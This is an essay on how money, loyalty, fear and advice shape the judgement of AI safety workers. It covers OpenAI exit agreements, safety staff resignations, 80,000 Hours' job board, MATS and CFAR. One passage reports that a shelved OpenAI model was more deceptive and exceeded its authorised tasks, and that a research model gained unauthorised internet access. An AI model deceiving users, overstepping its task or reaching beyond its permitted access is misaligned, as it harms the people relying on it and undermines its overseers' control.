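Departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential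 equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision.

Altman's defence matters less because the threat could work without being carried out. An employee who signed to protect her shares would never learn whether the company would have taken them, and if every departing employee signed, the company would have no shares to cancel.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, refused to sign when he resigned in 2024 because he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company. Time put the shares at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, so losing them would have left the family with roughly $350,000. He later said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He kept the shares in the end, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*,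 a copy of his Wikipedia entry. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his choice is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up. Even after refusing, he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff that February, had meant to leave quietly anyway, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. The agreements changed his mind. He wrote that OpenAI had kept them secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. He also pointed out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the group that advised the chief executive on dangerous models, then used her shares to stop her from telling the public or the government why.

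Loyalty to friends can silence people who leave a company, and so can the company's threats. Saunders would have stayed quiet out of loyalty even if OpenAI had threatened nobody, and a ban on exit agreements wouldn't have changed that. Kokotajlo, Saunders and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a public letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks without retaliation, and for ways to raise them anonymously.

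Shares can also make people more independent. An employee who has earned and sold hers can afford to resign on principle, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to. Anthropic's flotation might therefore free some staff to disagree once they can sell. Financial pressure is probably strongest on people whose largest grants are still a year or two away.

### Those who leave and those who stay

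Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He said his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, he announced he was joining Anthropic to do similar work.

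Leike had evidently not come to see everything as his employer did. He had lost confidence in one company but still thought a frontier company was the right place for his research. Someone seeking influence would leave when managers stopped listening and join a company whose managers might listen more. Someone who just wanted to continue research that needs large models would make the same move, and the two reasons may not have felt separate to him.

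Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter to his colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and several connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation that faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. His letter comes closer than any of the other statements to describing a change of judgement from the inside. But Sharma didn't name any decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so nobody can check his account against what the company did.

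Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a New York Times essay as the company began testing advertising in ChatGPT. She didn't object to all advertising, but she feared that OpenAI would come under growing pressure to exploit what people had told the chatbot in confidence. She had joined hoping to help the company anticipate such problems, and had concluded that it was no longer asking the questions she came to answer. Her complaint was about commercial incentives rather than extinction, and it is fairly easy to test because anyone can watch what OpenAI does with its advertisements.

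These people's statements describe what happened after they joined a company, so they aren't evidence for the earlier steps of the chain. None of them wrote that urgency had drawn them in against their better judgement.

Resignations like these attract attention, but people who stop objecting seldom announce it. A researcher might raise a concern in March, raise it more gently in June and leave it out in September. She may not remember deciding to drop it. We therefore can't work out from a list of people who quit how many of those who stayed have changed their minds, or whether they had good reasons.

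Resignations also change the group that remains. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his estimate would be more informative alongside the departure rate for other staff. But Saunders adds that many, perhaps all, of the people who had joined him in arguing against releasing the most dangerous class of model had left by then.

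Suppose half of a team of 30 trust the company. If two of those 15 people resign, along with 12 of the 15 who don't trust it, the share who trust the company rises from 50% to 81%, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the team before and after could easily conclude that the company had persuaded its staff. The resignations may affect the company's decisions in much the same way as a real change of opinion would.

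### Whether safety staff change decisions

Staff who keep their own judgement still have to influence what the company does. Two costly decisions OpenAI made in the autumn of 2026 look like evidence that they can. In one, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

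OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. It says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

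A company that cared only about speed would have found these decisions hard to make, and safety staff presumably ran the tests that led to the first. The staff's effect on the outcome is less clear. A manager who thought only about sales might also have shelved the model, because business customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Customers didn't wait long for a successor, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that gets onto the internet without permission is a security failure that most companies would want to contain, if only because they fear regulators and lawsuits.

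Suppose OpenAI would have shelved such a model 40% of the time without a strong safety team and 60% of the time with one. The team would then deserve credit for one in three of the models shelved, but nobody could tell from a single case whether the team had made the difference. The most informative case would be one in which safety staff asked for a delay, the evidence was ambiguous, the sales staff objected and no outsider knew about it, but few such cases become public.

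Saunders and several colleagues won a promise from OpenAI about dangerous models, which is better evidence of inside influence. But Saunders also felt that the company's leaders ignored his suggestions for running it in a way he could accept. He advises people to watch for signs that managers are withholding information from them or keeping them away from power, and he thinks leaving is the safest default when they can no longer uphold their principles.

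Outside pressure clearly mattered to the exit agreements. OpenAI began to withdraw them only after Vox had made them public, and Saunders credits significant pressure from inside and outside the company. Current employees couldn't have campaigned against terms the company had hidden from them, so staff pressure came after the publicity, which probably depended on former employees.

Safety-minded companies also use their influence to oppose outside control. An early version of SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, would have created a Frontier Model Division, a public body to advise the state's attorney general. Anthropic argued that the division's mandate was too vague and that it might harm startups, and legislators removed it from the bill. Saunders thought the division could have hired experts to represent the public, and that Anthropic should have tried to improve it. He accepted that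 it might have worked badly, and gave Anthropic some credit for later describing the amended bill as a "feasible compliance burden". It isn't clear from this episode whether Anthropic's safety researchers agreed with the company's objections, but their reputation may have given those objections more weight with legislators either way.

### Outside groups that need the companies

An evaluator who works for a nonprofit can face some of the same pressures as a company employee. Her group may depend on AI companies for early access to models, free computing power to test them and donations to pay her. A company can withdraw any of these without giving a reason, and she knows this when she writes her report.

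Near the end of *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon lists three norms to describe how this might affect the field's beliefs. The first is to take arguments at face value and not question people's motives, even when those people receive money or computing power from the AI industry. The second is that people who receive such support should not alienate the industry unnecessarily by, for example, saying how good a pause would be. The third is that if many clever or senior people dismiss an idea, there is probably something wrong with it.

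Salamon thinks each norm is useful on average. But she believes conflicts between them have sometimes led the field to false beliefs, and worries that they make the field easier for AI companies to manipulate. Suppose ten senior researchers say nothing in favour of a pause. A newcomer thinks each of them would stay silent 90% of the time if a pause were a bad idea, and 50% of the time if it were a good one. If she started with a 50% chance that a pause is a good idea, and treats the silences as independent, she should now put that chance at about 0.3%.

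But if eight of the ten depend on AI companies and would have kept quiet anyway, only the other two silences are informative. Her estimate should fall to about 24%, which is still worth taking seriously. To make that correction, she would have to ask who has a reason to keep quiet, which the first norm discourages. The second norm leads people to keep quiet and the third leads her to treat their silence as evidence, so the error doesn't require anyone to lie or take a bribe.

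Donations from Anthropic's staff could greatly increase this dependence. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Not all of this will go to AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a full account of which groups will receive it, or how much has reached those that criticise Anthropic.

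The donors may attach no conditions. Many want the field to be independent, and some may deliberately fund their employer's critics. They could also reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient Giving, which would help any group whose work that funder dislikes. But the advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they weren't rewarded for it, so gifts without conditions may still affect what people conclude.

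Gifts of shares also tie a charity's income to the company's value until the shares are sold. A group that expects $10 million in Anthropic shares would lose $5 million if a law against training larger models halved the share price. The group might well support the law anyway, but its director would have to explain to her staff why they were campaigning for a law that could lead to layoffs among them, and she might find it easier to work on another policy first.

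An evaluator who refuses all help from AI companies can test only models that have already been released, and she may find a dangerous ability months too late. A group could accept access to unreleased models but refuse money, or take donations only from people with no stake in an AI company. It could also publish what it receives, so that readers can decide how much weight to give its silence on a subject.

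## How career advisers, training programmes and safety organisations have responded

Many people read a career guide, take a fellowship or talk to friends in the field before deciding whether to join a frontier AI company, so advisers and training programmes have a chance to slow the decision down. 80,000 Hours has influenced career decisions from the start. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that about 24 people came to its first talk, at Oxford in 2010, and that about six of them eventually changed their lives completely.

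### Advice about working for the companies

80,000 Hours first reviewed jobs at the leading AI companies in June 2023. Its recommendation was already "it's complicated", but it viewed the companies more favourably then. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety among the main advantages of working there. It also guessed that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm.

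In May 2024, the month OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite its review of working at frontier AI companies. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more worried about these jobs. The new version, published that August, kept the same recommendation but added much new reasoning. 80,000 Hours now thought most jobs at the companies, including those in sales and HR, mainly speed up AI. It told readers to avoid them unless they felt "awesome" about the company's leaders. It also put less weight on the chance to influence a company from inside, which it said "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job.

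This advice is for people who want leverage and are choosing an employer, but 80,000 Hours also tries to protect their judgement after they join. In 2023 it relayed experts' advice to assume that any workplace will affect you psychologically, and suggested saving enough to live on for six to 12 months. In 2024 it added that high pay, and shares that reward people for staying, lead some employees to leave later than they think they should. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. It has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk.

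Speaking up at work is harder than it sounds. At 23, one reader of Koehler's post had reported a bullying manager. The company investigated and fired the manager, but the reader called it the hardest thing they had ever done, and quit straight afterwards. Another reader had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, suspected retaliation but couldn't prove it, and kept quiet from then on. Both readers won, but an engineer who objects to the launch of a new model may well lose.

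Zvi Mowshowitz thinks 80,000 Hours is too permissive. In remarks from its podcast that another reader quoted, he said people could reasonably take a real safety job at a company if they had checked its safety work. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to help build frontier models for career capital. He thought only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people worldwide were directly advancing the dangerous systems, and that people worried about the danger should not be among them.

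By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) had changed little since August 2024. It still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and said they might succeed in building highly powerful general AI "in the next few decades". But the 80,000 Hours job board manager thinks five years is quite plausible. The difference matters because the review recommends company jobs partly for their career capital, which is less useful to people who have less time to use it.

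Todd's advice from May 2026 is more pointed. He thinks people should question their motives if they conclude that they would be most useful at a famous, fast-growing, well-paying company, since that is "a very convenient place to be in". He suggests that they find friends who will call them out, and write down in advance what they will do if the company crosses a certain line. He expects people to become more like their colleagues, and thinks most who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years there. Still, he would be frightened if the top companies employed nobody who worried about safety.

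Todd also warns against planning too narrowly. He thinks everyone should look at least five or ten years ahead, because there will still be useful work to do after the first very powerful systems arrive. He argues that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly generous, because if she produces nothing while she trains, she will do the equivalent of 4.8 ordinary years of work in the remaining four, compared with five years of work without the training. She needs a gain of 25% to break even, though Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20%.

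His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, offered a simpler calculation for people who feel they can't be idle between jobs. Someone who expects to stay in her next job for two years can spend two extra months looking for it and still come out ahead if it pays 10% more.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this advice changes what people do. 80,000 Hours based its review on three surveys of people with relevant expertise, and those surveys can't show what happened to its readers. Before and after an advice call, it could ask people with a job offer from an AI company what they intend to do. A few years later, it could check whether those who had written down conditions for leaving had left when the conditions were met.

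### The dispute over OpenAI's job adverts

A job board reaches people who would never read a long, careful review. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, publicly asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its board. He said OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and provided far less. He also cited the secret exit agreements and former board member Helen Toner's account of Sam Altman misleading the board. Arnold accepted that some individuals might do good at OpenAI, but he thought this took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, so a public list was the wrong way to send people there.

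The head of the job board had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer, because a harmful organisation could still offer a useful job. After the news stories a month earlier, the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

Some critics thought this came late. One had emailed 80,000 Hours in May 2023 about non-safety jobs on the board, and had posted more examples in February 2024. Others doubted that disclaimers could have much effect on a board whose tagline described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours reworded the disclaimers during the discussion.

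One critic questioned the value of the advert, as distinct from the value of the job. The critic argued that anyone able to do valuable safety work at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so the advert mostly affects people who were unsure about applying, and persuades them by making the job look approved. The critic probably underestimates how easily a good candidate can miss a particular vacancy. But the argument does mean that 80,000 Hours needs a reason for listing a job beyond the job being useful.

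The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust OpenAI's descriptions of its own teams. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that one alignment job was really capabilities work that paid lip service to safety. At those odds, filling the job does more good than harm on average only if a real safety job does over one and a half times as much good as a disguised one does harm. The head of the job board didn't expect the team descriptions to be straightforward lies, but said that view could change if the team's published research didn't match its description.

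Another participant proposed settling part of the argument by asking visitors in a survey whether they thought 80,000 Hours endorsed the organisations it listed. If fewer than 10% thought so, this critic would view the board's approach more favourably. Such a survey would be cheap, but nobody in the discussion reported having done one.

An academic who works on AI governance raised the complaint again in 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel. The academic followed the links from the channel's first long video to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The review of whether to take such jobs was much harder to find. The academic suggested asking visitors to complete a short questionnaire before they could see these listings, as people sometimes must before they buy risky investments. 80,000 Hours said its policy was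 not to list capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

### An all-hands-on-deck job board

80,000 Hours' job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July 2026. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, the board's manager explains that AI models had improved faster than the manager expected that year, and that the world seemed to be entering "an all-hands-on-deck situation". The board would still list jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security. It would also keep junior jobs in the other fields, mainly because people might learn skills there that they could later use in work on AI.

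The adviser has narrowed the options for everyone who uses its job board, but that doesn't make the decision a distortion. The manager gives reasons a calm person could accept, admits the decision could be wrong, and links to three other boards that list more of the excluded jobs.

The reasoning is weakest on how much a person can achieve. The manager grants that progress is easier in fields such as global health, but thinks the urgency and importance of AI outweigh this, without saying by how much. If AI is ten times as important as malaria, but an experienced malaria specialist is one-twentieth as likely to achieve anything in it, she would do twice as much good by staying in her field. The manager replies that people's skills usually transfer between causes, which is more convincing for an accountant than for a malaria specialist.

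According to 80,000 Hours, 88% of its job board's users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI since the organisation's first shift towards AI in 2025, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. But people who wanted other jobs may have left because of that shift, and those who stayed could click only on what the board listed.

Governments, universities and charities also advertise AI jobs, so the new policy doesn't specifically favour frontier companies. Its effect depends on how many of the listings and applications are for jobs at those companies, and 80,000 Hours gave no figure for this when it announced the change.

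80,000 Hours has also begun to use urgency to encourage people to seek advice. *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and tells people in public life that what they say about AI may matter unusually much for a brief time. Both claims could be true, and talking to an adviser is a small commitment. But if the mere urgency effect is real, an opportunity that seems about to close will attract some people regardless of its merits.

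80,000 Hours gives three examples of OpenAI staff using their position to influence AI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. The other two concern Jade Leung, who is now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote an influential forecast called AI 2027. Both had left OpenAI before they did the work that 80,000 Hours praises.

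### How MATS spreads its bets

MATS could affect people's plans earlier, because many of its fellows haven't yet chosen an employer. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that MATS works rather like an index fund. His central estimate for AGI was around 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028, but he didn't want the programme to depend on any one date. At the time, about 27% of the programme was devoted to testing models for dangerous abilities, 26% to interpretability and 18% to overseeing and controlling AI systems, with smaller shares for governance, security and the theory of agents. A committee of 20 to 40 senior people in the field rates would-be mentors, and MATS adds some choices of its own in case the committee is biased.

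This is a sensible way to avoid treating a forecast as a fixed date. Kidd even sees room for research that might normally take decades, because AI systems may one day do most of it quickly. About three-quarters of fellows also stay for at least another six months after the first three, which should give them more time to think about what to do next. But fellows who research different topics may still end up working for the same kinds of employer. The mentors include staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as people from nonprofits, universities and government, and a fellow can study almost any of these topics while planning to work at a company.

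Kidd called the race "very reckless" and said that slowing it down was "ultimately a job for governments", because the companies face a problem they can only solve together. He thought the companies were mainly trying to make money. Someone who also expects AGI to arrive anyway, as Kidd does, could calmly train researchers for these companies and still wish the companies would slow down.

Yet governance made up only about 10% of the programme, which is a little odd. Kidd explained that other fellowships specialise in it and that the committee tends to rate governance proposals lower, perhaps because the work is harder to do well.

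### Who vouches for whom

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, with relatively few interviews about governance. The published summary covers mentoring, skills and selection, but doesn't discuss applicants' motives or how much urgency they feel. Employers might not know much about either, since few applicants would tell an interviewer that they were panicking.

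The interviews suggest how established organisations could attract people even without urgency. Few senior researchers are free to supervise others, so employers look for recruits who need little supervision. Employers can tolerate few mistakes, and they put most trust in having worked with someone, or in a strong reference from a colleague who has. Ordinary academic references count for little because, according to one remark in the summary, every professor calls their students brilliant.

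Suppose a hundred equally good fellows finish a programme, and 40 of them had mentors from the same large company. The company hires 20% of the fellows its staff can vouch for and 5% of the others, so it hires 11 people, eight of whom its staff already knew. In a few years those eight can supervise fellows and write references for them. A new nonprofit with two senior researchers can't compete with this, even if every fellow would prefer to work there.

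Interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of qualities such as research taste and independence, which a fellow could show to any employer. Employers would probably still give more weight to a form from a famous mentor. Some interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does. Trials would help people whom nobody can vouch for, provided they can take a month off work.

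Nobody seems to have tested whether either idea changes where people end up working. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 findings on hiring had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't specifically checked, but that its broad categories of researcher still seemed sound.

### An organisation in an emergency

Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to help people worried about AI think more clearly. CFAR (2025) dates its main period of activity to 2012–2020 and says it played a significant role in forming the AI safety community. About 1,900 people attended a CFAR programme that lasted at least four and a half days.

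In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety, but it had been close to the cause for years. In a December 2025 CFAR update, Salamon writes that most donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, many of whom gave because it found recruits for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her account of what went wrong covers the whole period, so it can't show how much the 2016 announcement changed.

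She was frightened about AI all the time. "I was in an emergency," she writes. She tried to take an interest in the guests at her workshops, but she paid most attention to those who might do good safety research, give money or spread the group's ideas. People with unusual practical skills or different ways of doing research could have broadened her thinking, but she was too tired to care. Other leaders judged people similarly, and the community around CFAR narrowed too.

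Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and many instructors had a very hard time. Salamon also found public criticism threatening, because she believed staff would lose heart if even a few people said CFAR was doing it wrong. She responded partly by withholding information about how CFAR worked, so that outsiders couldn't criticise its plans.

Salamon's is probably the clearest first-hand account of alarm narrowing what an organisation could see, but she wrote it years later, after she had changed her mind. Fear also wasn't the only pressure on her, since a centre whose donors pay for recruits will look for them even if its director isn't afraid.

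CFAR has since changed its workshops and its working arrangements. It no longer tells guests or staff that they should make sacrifices because CFAR will help with AI risk. Instructors now work very part-time, so most of them don't depend on CFAR for income or a sense of purpose, which makes it easier for them to ask whether it should change course or close. Salamon says she would rather close it than go back to the old approach. Part-time work directly addresses the problem of judging an organisation that pays you, though a frontier AI company could hardly adopt it.

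The workshop in November 2025 relieved her. She felt relaxed around the guests, and another instructor reported liking them for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. In their favourite activity, the guests took turns of about ten minutes helping each other with whatever they chose. Similar earlier exercises had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

A typical workshop has about 25 guests, and people who disliked the old CFAR had little reason to return, so the exit survey was less likely to include their views. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, publicly opposed the restart. Salamon acknowledges that randomised trials haven't verified most of what CFAR teaches, and nobody seems to have tracked whether the new workshops affect people's career choices.

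CFAR may also struggle to fund the new approach. Guests from effective altruism used to be willing to pay $3,900 partly because they expected the workshop to help them do more good. CFAR has given up that selling point and its appeal to donors worried about AI, and doesn't yet have a proven way to support itself.

### Support for frightened and exhausted people

Therapy, coaching and peer support can address alarm about AI risk before it affects people's plans. People in effective altruism have set up several such services. Nobody seems to have published a study that followed AI safety workers through one and recorded which jobs they took afterwards.

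With less anxiety, the engineer might realise she has time for a doctorate, or she might feel able to take a stressful job at an AI company that she would otherwise have refused. A service could count either choice as a success if she was well and would endorse it on reflection.

Making friends may help people as much as counselling does. Many of CFAR's guests told Salamon that a workshop was the first place they had made friends since college, a decade or more earlier. If the engineer's only close friends are colleagues who share her fears, friends from elsewhere might also improve her judgement.

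Other people look for relief in having something to do. In 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel whose first long video told the story of AI 2027, in which AI might wipe out humanity within a few years. One viewer came away feeling that "there's nothing I can do" and asked for practical steps in later videos. Another, who had been avoiding the story to protect their mental health, was grateful for the presenter's manner. Practical steps probably make people feel better, but when the nearest one is a job board, the quickest way to escape the dread is to apply for a job.

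### Rules about conflicts of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to protect judgement once someone has a stake in a company. 80,000 Hours warns readers that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire a person who still owns shares in a former employer. It also discloses its own conflict of interest where it links to an article by Holden Karnofsky, noting in a footnote that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

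Readers who reach the footnote can take this into account, but disclosure doesn't make the person with the conflict any less biased. A stricter rule could require a charity's staff to sell their shares in AI companies, or to stay out of decisions about any company where they have a close relative. Selling shares is fairly simple, but ties to relatives, former colleagues and donors are harder to deal with. A small field that excluded everyone with such ties might have few experts left.

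Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety organisations that have written rules of this kind, or compared their conclusions with those of organisations that haven't. A grant-maker could at least ask its applicants for a copy of their rules.

### Jobs outside the companies

An engineer can refuse a company's offer more easily if she has another one. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and university groups, and says there are many more such options than there used to be. Todd's example is the nonprofit Redwood Research, which helped pioneer research on controlling AI systems that might have bad goals. Kidd says there is plenty of grant money and about a dozen venture capital firms invest in companies focused on AI safety.

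A grant can pay the engineer to work independently for a year, but it won't provide a supervisor. If nobody works alongside her, nobody can give her the kind of reference that employers trust, and she might then find it harder to get her next job than if she had joined a company.

The academic who criticised the job board thinks universities have suffered too. In the academic's view, funders lost interest in universities because the most exciting work seemed to be happening inside the companies, while ethically motivated people who might have accepted academic pay got "a green light" to join those companies. The academic believes universities produced fewer independent critics and government advisers as a result. That may be true of work on frontier AI in particular, but most of the researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI* were still academics or students.

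A funder could test whether independent posts make people less likely to join frontier companies. If it had more good applicants than it could support, it could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare how many of the winners and losers had joined a frontier company two years later.

### A wider public

A broader movement might make people feel less personally responsible. The engineer has less reason to think that everything depends on her if millions of people share her concern and some of them vote. Ngo's call for legitimacy and ControlAI's briefings for British lawmakers are both steps towards such a movement.

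80,000 Hours' YouTube channel is another attempt. Its first long video had 178,000 views within three days and later passed 800,000, but view counts don't measure whether anyone feels less alone with the problem. MATS mostly keeps out of public campaigning, partly because of legal limits on American charities, and Kidd thinks it would be bad for AI safety to become a political football.

New supporters may also compete for the same jobs. Kidd says applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, have been growing by roughly 370% a year. If everyone who takes the warnings seriously tries to get a job in the field, employers will turn most of them away, and the few organisations that can hire quickly will have even more applicants to choose from.

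Supporters would need things they could do without changing jobs. 80,000 Hours now tells lawyers, teachers and financial professionals that they can greatly influence how society responds to AI if they learn enough about it. A teacher could help write her school's rules on AI, for example, without having to apply to anyone.
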